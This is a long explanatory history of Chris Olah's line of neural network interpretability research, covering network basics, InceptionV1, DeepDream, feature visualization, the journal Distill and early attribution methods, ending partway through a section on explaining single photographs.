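# From DeepDream to Anthropic's circuits research: how one line of neural network interpretability developed, 2015–2026

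## What the research tries to explain, and the ideas needed to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network, a program that nobody wrote by hand, by working out which parts of it do what. Chris Olah, a Canadian machine learning researcher, coined the name. He has pursued the idea since about 2015 with a changing group of colleagues, first at Google, then at OpenAI, and since 2021 at Anthropic, an AI company he co-founded. The group began with networks that sort photographs into categories and now studies the language models behind commercial chatbots. Researchers at other companies and at universities have adopted its methods, and some of the people who helped invent those methods now doubt parts of the underlying theory.

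### Neurons, weights and gradients

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and the last list is the answer. The unit that produces one number in a layer is a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation.

The arithmetic inside a neuron is simple. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias and, in many networks, replaces a negative result with zero:

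activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are activations from the layer before, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. An invented neuron with a bias of −1 might take its inputs from three neurons, which respond to wheels (weight 0.8), windows (0.5) and fur (−0.6). A photograph of a car produces a wheel activation of 2, a window activation of 1 and no fur activation, so the sum is 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1. A photograph of a dog produces only a fur activation of 3, so the sum is −1.8 − 1 = −2.8 and the neuron outputs zero. Anyone who knew what the three inputs stood for could tell from the weights alone that this is a crude car detector. In a real network, a neuron has hundreds of inputs, and they have no labels.

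Nobody picks the weights either. They start as random numbers. During training a computer runs the network on examples with known answers and condenses its errors into a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

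where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step, and the process repeats, often millions of times. In the toy neuron, the activation on the car photograph rises by 2 for every unit added to the wheel weight, because the wheel activation is 2. Raising that weight from 0.8 to 0.81 lifts the output from 1.1 to 1.12. A procedure called backpropagation applies the same reasoning layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and yields the gradient for all the weights in one pass.

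Backpropagation also works when the weights are fixed and the input varies. The gradient then shows how to change each pixel to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. Much of Olah's early work uses backpropagation this way, beginning with DeepDream, the hallucinatory images that Google researchers published in 2015.

### Why the code does not help

The code that defines a network is short and readable. It specifies the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and how the layers connect. Training changes only the weights, so the same code runs before training, when the outputs are noise, and after it, when they are good. In *Chris Olah*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo pointed out that a network trained to recognize cats contains no section of code for telling a whisker from a tail.

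In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the design, training data and training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the water, light and trellis, but they cannot predict the exact structure that results. When they look inside the trained system, they find matrices holding billions of numbers.

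Olah has built his career on this puzzle. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he observed that people had tried hard and failed to write programs by hand for the tasks that networks now perform, yet training produces such programs automatically. "Somehow those numbers correspond to a computer program," he said. He wanted to know what that program was, partly for safety and partly out of curiosity.

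A trained neural network may not contain a program that a person could read. Training rewards correct answers and, as Amodei concedes, nothing in it rewards being easy to understand, so a network might reach its answers through millions of tiny interactions that no shorter description captures. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he thinks people can genuinely understand neural networks if they put in enough effort, and he called this a big bet that most others were not making. The question can't be settled from first principles, so researchers have to examine the inner workings of particular networks to find out.

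### InceptionV1 and the transformer

Until 2021, Olah's group mostly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google also called GoogLeNet. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) aimed to add layers, and neurons in each layer, without increasing the computation needed to run the network. Their design won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. InceptionV1 gives each photograph 1,000 scores, one for each category in the contest, such as "carbonara", "snorkel" and "frying pan" (Carter, 2019). A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

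InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. In a convolution, each neuron receives input only from a small window of the layer below, perhaps 3 positions by 3, and the network reuses the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner of a photograph will also respond to the same edge at the bottom right. Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of activations called a channel, and a layer contains hundreds of channels. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer called mixed4b outputs a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels, or 100,352 numbers. Because all positions in a channel share their weights, researchers usually treat the channel as a single neuron and write "4b:373" for channel 373 of mixed4b.

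The word "mixed" refers to the network's building block, the inception module. *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains that the module runs several convolutions with windows of different sizes side by side and merges their channels into one layer. In mixed4b, the parallel branches supply 160, 224, 64 and 64 channels, which add up to the layer's 512. The module reduces computation mostly by using filters with a window of a single position. Applying 224 filters of size 3 by 3 directly to the 512 channels of the layer below would take 3 × 3 × 512 × 224 weights, a little over a million. The module first uses single-position filters to reduce the 512 channels to 112, then applies the larger filters to those, which takes about 283,000 weights in total. Reductions like this kept the whole network to 7 million weights, according to *The History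 Began from AlexNet* (2018), compared with 60 million for AlexNet, which won the same contest in 2012.

The network has nine of these modules in a row, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. The digit marks a stage in which the grid keeps the same size, and the letter gives the module's order within that stage. Descriptions of the network give different depths only because people count layers differently. Carter counts about ten, which roughly matches the number of modules. Szegedy and colleagues count 22, because each module is two convolutions deep and there are a few plain layers before and after the modules.

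Neurons at different depths of the network respond to different things. Olah and colleagues at Google generated a picture for every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b and published them in an appendix to *Feature Visualization*. At 3a the pictures show textures, and each neuron covers only a small patch of the photograph. At 3b the textures are more complex but still local. By 4a recognizable things such as bookshelves appear. Researchers call a property that a network represents this way a feature.

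Since 2021 the group has mostly studied transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers are made up of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, computing anew for each text which tokens to copy from. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons like the one in the toy example and work on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It is trained largely by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text. A transformer's neurons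 do not slide across a picture, and researchers cannot look at an image of what they respond to, so the group had to rework many of its tools when it moved to transformers.

### What counts as an explanation

People use the word "interpretability" for several different activities, and a result from one of them often proves less than it seems to.

Much of the research tries to explain single decisions. Suppose InceptionV1 labels a photograph "snorkel" and someone wants to know why. A program can compute the gradient of the snorkel score with respect to each pixel and brighten the pixels where it is large, producing a saliency map. If the bright area covers the water and misses the tube, the user has a reason to distrust the label. However, the map applies only to that photograph, and it doesn't show what the layers between the input and the output did with the influential pixels. Saliency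 maps are one form of attribution, the general name for estimates of how much one part of the input or the network contributed to an output.

Researchers use a probe to test whether a network holds a particular piece of information. They run thousands of photographs through the network, record the activations at one layer and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the camera was under water. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that layer in a form that is easy to extract, though later layers may not use it. A large enough probe can also learn to work out the answer itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

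Reverse engineering tries to explain how a network computes its output. The researcher has to establish what individual parts respond to, then show from the weights how later parts arise from earlier ones. OpenAI gives an example on the page introducing its Microscope, a public catalogue of neuron images. In InceptionV1, neuron 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Olah's group calls a set of connected parts like this a circuit. Someone who doubts the claim can inspect the weights that join the three neurons, or show the network cars without wheels. The method is laborious, since a finding like this covers three neurons out of thousands.

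Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set this kind of work apart from saliency maps and similar methods, and his own research moved towards it gradually. *Feature Visualization* (2017) still describes attribution and making images that show what parts of a network respond to as the field's two main threads. Neither requires reading the network's weights. At OpenAI the weights became the main evidence. *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that set out the circuits work there, says the researchers had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". A year later Olah told 80,000 Hours that he and his collaborators could read entire algorithms off a network's weights. On his own site he describes his work as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms".

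### Olah before Google

Olah came to the field without a degree. He enrolled at the University of Toronto to study mathematics and left after about a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune profile, *Who is Chris Olah?* (2026). Olah told 80,000 Hours that around the time of the G20 summit in Toronto, police raided the home of a man he knew slightly from a local technology club and mistook a hobby chemistry lab for bomb-making. Olah took time off from his studies to attend the trial, where the man was acquitted on all charges, and never went back. The interviewer dates this to 2009, which cannot be right because the summit took place in June 2010. The Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* (2012) gives Olah's age as 19, which suggests that he was about 18 when he left. Neither the short biography on his own site nor the TIME profile mentions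 the episode.

The Thiel Fellowship pays people under 20 to pursue their own projects. Olah proposed free design software for 3D printers and received $100,000 over two years. After about a year he switched to machine learning, partly because of Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks in Toronto. Nielsen held a seminar to rehearse the material and then treated Olah more or less as a graduate student. Olah turned down a doctoral place with Yoshua Bengio. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, a senior engineer there, offered him an internship at Google Brain, a research group of about 30 people. The internship lasted two years.

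In those years Olah also wrote a blog that explained machine learning with careful diagrams, and 80,000 Hours credits it with millions of readers. Olah explains its success by saying that he was not exceptional at illustration or in his knowledge of machine learning, but may for a while have been the best in the world at combining the two. By 2012 or 2013 he was friends with Amodei, then a graduate student, with whom he later co-founded Anthropic.

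The dates of Olah's time at Google are a little uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in Fortune that he spent three years there from 2015, but Olah guessed five or six, which would put his arrival earlier. The table uses the Fortune dates. For the Anthropic years, it lists the paper that began the work on transformers, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes that paper to a team under Olah that included Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson.

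| Years | Employer | Networks studied | Main publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Google (Google Brain) | Image classifiers, chiefly InceptionV1 | *Feature Visualization*, 2017 |
| 2018–2020 | OpenAI | InceptionV1, later also CLIP, a model that links images and text | *Zoom In*, 2020 |
| From 2021 | Anthropic | Transformer language models | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021 |

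## The DeepDream work at Google, 2015–2016

In June 2015, Olah, then an intern at Google, and two of the company's software engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, published a blog post of strange pictures. They had made them by adjusting the pixels of an image until chosen parts of a classifier responded more strongly. Two weeks later they released the code under the name DeepDream. Most people enjoyed the pictures as art, but the method came from researchers who had wanted since 2009 to know what the neurons deep inside a network respond to.

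### Activation maximization

An easy way to study a neuron is to run thousands of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. Someone then has to guess what those photographs have in common. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed computing a picture instead and called the method activation maximization. With the network's weights θ fixed, they looked for the input x that makes the activation h of a chosen neuron as large as possible:

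x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The condition fixes the norm at ρ because the search could otherwise keep raising the activation by making every pixel more extreme.

The search begins with random pixels. A computer runs the image through the network, uses backpropagation to find how fast the activation would change as each pixel rises, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps:

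x ← x + η · ∂h/∂x

It then rescales the image to the set norm and repeats until the activation stops rising.

Suppose the toy car detector from the previous section took its inputs from three pixels with the values 2, 1 and 0. The gradient with respect to the pixels is the three weights, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6. One step with η = 0.1 changes the pixels to 2.08, 1.05 and −0.06, and the activation rises from 1.1 to 1.225. The finished picture for a first-layer neuron is therefore a copy of its weights. For deeper neurons, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the computer must recalculate it at every step.

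Erhan and colleagues tried this search on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. They started it from nine random points, and to their surprise most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. Neurons in higher layers produced more complicated patterns, such as corners. But with patches 20 pixels square, the runs ended at different patterns, and the group doubted that, with much larger images, a simple picture could describe a neuron in a deep layer. They thought convolutional networks might avoid the problem.

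In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to a convolutional network trained on the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet challenge. They maximized the score of a whole category, such as a breed of dog, minus a penalty for large pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the softmax probability because the probability of "dog" also rises when the scores of all the other categories fall, even if the image looks no more like a dog. Some of the resulting images had recognizable parts, including dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

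### Why the unconstrained images look like noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated that experiment with some changes and continued the gradient ascent until the network gave the target category a probability of 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognizable to a person. They also tried mutating images at random and keeping those the network scored highest, which produced images resembling television static. For 45 of the 1,000 categories, this method found an image that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence.

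Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If changing each number by one unit added a thousandth of a point to the "banana" score, changing them all would add about 150 points, and nobody looking at the image would notice. The gradient finds such scattered changes easily, and nothing in the procedure favours changes that form the outline of a banana.

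Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was broader. A classifier learns only the boundaries between categories, so the region of possible images it labels "lion" may be far larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. Gradient ascent moves away from the boundary, deep into this region, and ends up far from any photograph. Training does not prevent this because the training images do not include static.

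The remedy is to restrict the search to images that resemble photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) had developed a version of this for a related problem in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They ran a photograph through a network, kept only the activations at one layer, and then searched, starting from noise, for another image that produced the same activations. Many images can produce the same activations, so they added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, which are usually similar in photographs. Several layers held enough information to rebuild the picture in photographic detail. From the network's final 1,000 activations, they rebuilt one photograph in five visibly different ways that gave practically equivalent network output.

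### Bananas and dumbbells

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) combined these ideas in *Inceptionism*. To make a picture of a banana, they started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise the banana score. They reported that this worked poorly until they also required the image to have the statistics of a natural photograph, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This half of their post added little to the method, and they linked to four earlier papers. Other groups were doing similar work. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), published the same month, introduced several new constraints for making the images more natural, along with free software for trying them.

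The post was more original in using such pictures to check what a network had learned. Developers train a network on examples and hope it learns what matters, such as that a fork has a handle and two to four tines. When the group generated pictures of dumbbells with one of Google's networks, every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They concluded that the network had not fully learned to distinguish the object from the person lifting it, and suggested that its training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm.

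The pictures are good evidence that arm-like shapes raise this network's dumbbell score, because a preference for smooth, photograph-like images could not have produced arms by itself. The cause is much less certain. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but they reported no count of the training photographs. Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest another possibility. Their starfish image contained the blue of water as well as the orange of a starfish, and they argued that the search produces whatever distinguishes one category from the others, which need not be the object itself. Arms could therefore help the network tell dumbbells from other metal objects even if some of the training photographs showed dumbbells lying on the floor.

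Gradient ascent searches for the image with the highest score, so the pictures also don't show that the network would fail on a dumbbell without an arm. A bare dumbbell might score a little lower and still receive the right label. Testing this would require comparing the network's results on photographs of dumbbells with and without arms, which the post doesn't do. The pictures did give Google's engineers a specific suspicion about the network that an overall accuracy figure would not have suggested.

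### Amplifying what a layer detects

The images that made the post famous used the gradient differently, in a way Mordvintsev had found on his own. He worked in Zurich on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of Google's results, and studied neural networks in the time Google lets engineers spend on side projects. Miller's *DeepDream*, adapted from his book on art made with AI, dates the discovery to the early hours of 18 May 2015. That date may be a few days late, because *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019) includes an image dated 16 May. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had been trying to increase the resolution of a real image by getting a network to add detail. Details appeared, "but not the ones I expected".

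Miller traces the idea to papers by a team at Oxford, whose approach, as he describes it, is the one Mahendran and Vedaldi used. They had reconstructed a photograph from the activations at one layer. Mordvintsev started with a photograph and strengthened whatever activations it already produced there. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook of code that Google later released, does this by maximizing the norm of a layer's activations, which amounts to maximizing

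E = ½ (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

where the a's are the activations of all the neurons in the layer. The gradient of E with respect to any one activation is that activation itself. A neuron firing at 10 therefore pulls on the pixels ten times as hard as a neuron firing at 1, and a silent neuron has no pull at all. Nobody has to choose a category or a neuron, because the photograph determines which neurons count. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, some bird neurons fire weakly. The first step makes the cloud a little more birdlike, those neurons fire harder, and after enough steps there is a detailed bird in the sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!"

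The released code uses InceptionV1 and, by default, layer 4c. It can process, for example, a photograph of a sky 1,024 pixels wide.

1. The program makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before. The smallest is about 373 pixels wide.
2. Starting with the smallest copy, it shifts the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction, runs it through the network as far as layer 4c, and computes the gradient of E with respect to the pixels.
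3. It adds the gradient to the image, scaled so that the average change is 1.5 units, and shifts the image back. It does this ten times.
4. It subtracts the original small copy, which leaves only the detail that the network has added. It enlarges that detail, adds it to the next larger copy and goes back to step 2, until it reaches full size.

The whole picture takes 40 steps. Working at several sizes produces creatures of different sizes, some inside others, because each neuron responds to a window of fixed size. A dog's face that fills the window covers much of the smallest copy but only a small part of the full photograph. The random shift discourages patterns that activate the network only at one exact alignment of the pixels.

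Users could also feed the result back in. The notebook crops the image by 5%, enlarges it to its former size and runs the procedure again, repeating this a hundred times. After a while, certain patterns keep appearing whether the starting image was a photograph or random noise.

Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the technique gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. The pictures support this: lower layers added strokes and ornaments, while higher layers added animals and buildings. The pictures also depend heavily on the training photographs. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and dogs appeared throughout the pictures. When the group used a network of the same design trained on a collection of place photographs assembled at MIT, the same procedure produced pagodas, towers and arches. This comparison is stronger evidence of that dependence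 than the dumbbells, because the group changed the training data and the pictures changed with it.

A DeepDream picture shows little about any single neuron. Layer 4c has hundreds of channels, and the procedure amplifies all the active ones together. The shapes that appear also depend on the photograph, since horizons tended to fill with towers and leaves with birds and insects.

### The code release and the public

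Mordvintsev posted his first images on an internal Google site in the middle of the night in Zurich, when it was afternoon at Google's California headquarters, and they spread quickly among the staff. According to The American Genius' *Why Google’s Deep Dream project is more than just a trippy tricky*, he then teamed up with Olah and Tyka, who was also a sculptor. Their two joint posts don't specify who did what. The artist Mario Klingemann recalled to Bailey that one image leaked to Reddit before the public knew how it was made.

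The first post appeared on 18 June 2015. KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net* reported 2,324 comments on it. Some commenters found the research deep, and one asked, "Should I be scared?" On 1 July, in response to questions from programmers and artists, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the notebook in *DeepDream* (2015) and asked people to tag their results #deepdream. The notebook ran on Caffe, a free neural network library, and anyone who could install Caffe could supply a photograph, pick a layer and choose how far to zoom.

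The look became a cliché after thousands of dog-faced images. In Business Insider's *Google released their AI dream code*, the programmer Samim Winiger explained that the "puppyslugs" kept appearing because most people were using the same network. Some artists tried to get different images. Kogan (2015), in *Deepdream prototypes*, amplified a lower layer and got shapes like chalices. Klingemann trained a network on album covers, and its "skull" category turned faces into skulls. He also switched off selected activations to see what textures remained, which he called "neural lobotomy". Researchers who study circuits use the same operation to test whether a neuron matters.

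Google encouraged the artistic use of DeepDream. Tyka (2016), in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, announced an exhibition and auction of 29 works at the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts in San Francisco in February 2016. Brueck (2016) reported in Fortune that the most expensive work sold for $8,000. Two articles on the foundation's website give different totals for the sale, almost $98,000 in *Inside Google’s First DeepDream Art Show* and roughly $84,000 in *Google’s Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*. Tyka later co-founded Google's Artists and Machine Intelligence programme.

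Mordvintsev continued the research. He told Bailey that he probably should have talked more about DeepDream while the public was interested, but he had wanted to understand how it worked, and that after three years he still couldn't say he did. In a 2020 talk, Olah listed the 2015 work with that of Erhan, Mahendran and Vedaldi, and Nguyen as steps in the development of feature visualization, his group's name for making images of this kind. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes how the company's researchers continued the original line of research while DeepDream "grew into a small art movement". They had turned from whole layers to individual neurons.

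## Feature visualization and the journal Distill, 2017–2018

After turning from whole layers to individual neurons, Google's researchers needed readable pictures and a place to publish hundreds of them. On 7 November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and their colleague Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, which explained how to make the pictures. A follow-up in March 2018 used such pictures to explain individual decisions by an image classifier. Both papers appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah had co-founded in March 2017.

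### A journal for explanations

By then, readers had opened the articles on Olah's blog more than two million times. Most had taken him between 50 and 200 hours to write, and he worried that explaining other people's discoveries counted for less than making them. He and Shan Carter, a software engineer at Google Brain, addressed that worry in an essay called "Research Debt". Its central passage, which appears in LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy*, compares research with programming. Programmers who write software in a hurry end up with code that is hard to change, a problem they call technical debt. Researchers who publish without a good explanation leave a similar debt, because everyone who comes after them has to struggle with the idea again.

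Distill launched on 20 March 2017 in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Carter and Olah (2017) complained in *Distill* that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but none that could publish an interactive diagram, so people who made such diagrams got no academic credit for them. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, wrote there that academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s". He wanted readers to change a model on the page and see at once what happened. In one early article, readers could feed samples to a network that generates handwriting and watch its activations.

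The web also suited research on neurons because a printed paper has room for only the few that its authors choose. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers every channel of InceptionV1, so readers could look up the ones the authors had not picked.

According to its submission rules, Distill judged articles on whether they advanced the field's discussion, how well they communicated and whether they were honest about their weaknesses. Authors submitted an article as a GitHub repository, and reviewers posted their comments there. Distill made the repository and the reviews public when it published the article. Readers could still raise objections after that, and if the author ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the margin. Distill refused work that authors had already published elsewhere in much the same form, partly so that nobody would mistake its articles for blog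 posts accompanying a "real" paper.

Editors could not handle their own papers, so the journal appointed an outside acting editor for each one. This was often necessary, because Olah or Carter wrote or co-wrote three of the five 2017 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*. Ian Goodfellow, a member of the steering committee, ran the review of *Feature Visualization*, and Justin Gilmer ran the review of the follow-up.

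Distill's editors at first coached authors through their drafts. This could take 20 to 80 hours an article, and it meant the editors were judging work they had helped to improve. They stopped in August 2018. By then, according to the editorial in Distill (2018), the journal had published 12 papers and reached more than a million readers. It had received 59 entries for its prize for clear explanations, towards which Olah had pledged $25,000, but had not yet awarded it. Distill stopped taking submissions in 2021.

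### What to maximize

Feature visualization uses the same gradient-ascent loop as DeepDream but starts from noise instead of a photograph. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert listed the quantities a researcher might maximize.

| Objective | What the computer maximizes |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions |
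| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer, as in DeepDream |
| Class score | The network's score for a category, before the softmax |
| Class probability | The probability of that category, after the softmax |

Olah and his coauthors used the channel objective for most of their pictures. For categories, they preferred to maximize the raw score rather than the probability, as Simonyan and colleagues had in 2013. They suggested another possible reason why the raw score gives better pictures, which is that the softmax is hard to optimize through, but they left the question open.

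A researcher could instead search the training photographs for the ones that activate a channel most, but photographs contain many things at once. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gave the example of channel 4b:409, which responds to photographs of dogs' heads. The photographs alone don't show whether the channel is responding to the whole head, only the snout, or a kind of fur that grows on heads. Gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation, and the picture it made for 4b:409 had a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head. Olah took this as confirmation that the channel detects something like a dog's head.

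### Suppressing the noise

Unrestricted gradient ascent usually ends in fine-grained static. This is partly because InceptionV1 shrinks its grids by moving a window two positions at a time instead of one. A window three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are in two windows and pixels 4 and 6 are in only one, so backpropagation tends to give odd pixels a larger gradient. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues said they did not fully understand the patterns.

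The remedies they surveyed fall into three families.

- **Frequency penalties.** The computer subtracts a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image slightly at every step. This removes the static, but it also weakens genuine edges.
- **Random transformations.** Besides the small random shift that DeepDream used, the computer can rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A dog's ear is still an ear after such changes, while the static stops working.
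- **Learned priors.** A second network learns to generate realistic images, and the search runs only among the images this network can produce. The results are the most lifelike of all. However, a convincing ear may then come from the image generator, and the neuron may have asked for something much vaguer.

The authors placed these methods on a scale from unrestricted search, which produces noise that has little to do with how the network behaves on photographs, to the photographs themselves, which contain misleading coincidences. They worked near the unrestricted end and avoided learned priors so that everything in a picture would be there because it made the neuron fire.

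### Searching in waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues thought their biggest technical contribution was probably a change in how the computer stores the picture. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of brightness. Slow waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves carry the fine detail. In photographs the slow waves are much stronger. The team had the computer adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel, and scaled the units so that a typical photograph uses every wave to the same extent. Changing a slow wave by one unit then alters the pixels much more than changing a fast wave by one unit.

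Two neighbouring pixels, p and q, show the effect. The computer can store them as a shared brightness s and a difference d, with the difference scaled down because neighbours in photographs are usually alike:

p = s + 0.2d,  q = s − 0.2d

Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 for each unit added to p and falls by 0.6 for each unit added to q. Ordinary gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 to p and subtracts 0.06 from q, so the neighbouring pixels move apart. In the new coordinates, the gradient is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for s and 0.2 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.32 for d. The same step size raises s by 0.04 and d by 0.032. Pixel p then rises by about 0.046 and q by about 0.034, so both get brighter and stay close together. The activation still rises, but by less. A difference between the two pixels can still build up, but only if the gradient keeps pointing that way over many steps.

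The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together, so the authors measured that correlation in the training photographs and removed it in the same way. Mordvintsev had already found that evening out the frequencies in the gradient greatly improved the pictures, and Olah worked out that this was equivalent to a change of coordinates.

Their standard recipe combined the new coordinates with random transformations and took 2,560 steps, compared with 40 in the DeepDream notebook. Each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

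"Feature Visualization" left open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also change where it ends. Even very long searches in ordinary pixels kept slowly improving, so they might eventually reach the same picture. But the new coordinates reduced the static even with every other restriction off, which suggests they may also change the result. If they do, the look of the pictures depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

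### Several pictures of one neuron

One picture shows one way of activating a neuron strongly, and there may be others. Olah and colleagues therefore generated several pictures at once and rewarded the computer for making them different. For each picture they computed a table G, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer fires at the same positions:

G[i, j] = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

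Here aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). Researchers who transfer the style of one painting to another image use the same table as a description of texture. The computer then maximizes the neuron's activation together with a diversity term:

C = − Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs of different pictures a and b

Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables. It is close to 1 when the pictures have the same textures, so the computer raises C by making the textures differ.

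The diversity term corrected at least one plausible misreading. A single picture for channel 4a:143 showed eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the authors concluded that the channel mostly responds to fur texture. The photographs they checked broadly supported this, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. For channel 5a:9, the method produced several kinds of ball. For 4e:55, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which don't fit a single concept.

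Because neurons like 4e:55 respond to a mixture of things, "Feature Visualization" questioned whether neurons are the right units for understanding a network. The paper also included pictures for combinations of neurons, which it called directions. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. Random combinations often looked meaningful too, though less often than single neurons. The paper reported having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and the group worked on this problem for years afterwards.

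"Feature Visualization" also acknowledges that pushing the generated images to differ from one another can add things that do not belong, such as stray eyes. This pressure may split a category in ways a person would not, for example by mixing kinds of ball that would be separate in a collection of photographs. The paper adds that feature visualization alone will never give a completely satisfactory understanding of a network.

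### Explaining one photograph

A picture of what a neuron responds to does not show whether the neuron affected a particular answer. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in March 2018, Google researchers combined these pictures with attribution to find out. The seven authors included Olah, Carter, Mordvintsev, Schubert and Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher who worked on data visualization. One example was a photograph that InceptionV1 labels "Labrador retriever".

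"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) runs a photograph through InceptionV1 and looks at one position in a middle layer. The raw result is a list of several hundred numbers, each measuring how strongly one channel fired. The paper replaces each channel number with that channel's feature visualization and sorts the list by activation, which produces a row of images showing floppy ears, snouts and fur. It calls this a semantic dictionary. The paper uses pictures instead of words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are.

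Next they estimated how much each detector contributed to each possible label, using a simple formula:

attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the detector's activation and y is the score for the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floppy-ear detector has an activation of 5, and each extra unit raises the Labrador score by 0.4 and the beagle score by 0.3. Its attribution is then 2.0 for Labrador and 1.5 for beagle, so it supports both breeds but favours Labrador by 0.5. The interface let a reader compare two labels this way, then move the cursor over a detector to see where in the photograph it had fired.

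The formula assumes that the rate stays the same as the activation changes. In a network with many layers, the rate usually changes, so switching the detector off would not necessarily lower the Labrador score by exactly 2.0. The paper described the estimate as sound between adjacent layers and less certain between layers farther apart, and noted that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable.

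The third step reduced the amount of information. A photograph produces 100,352 activations in layer 4b, far too many to look through. The researchers arranged them in a table A with 196 rows, one per position, and 512 columns, one per channel. They then approximated A as the product of two much smaller tables:

A ≈ S × C, with no negative numbers in S or C

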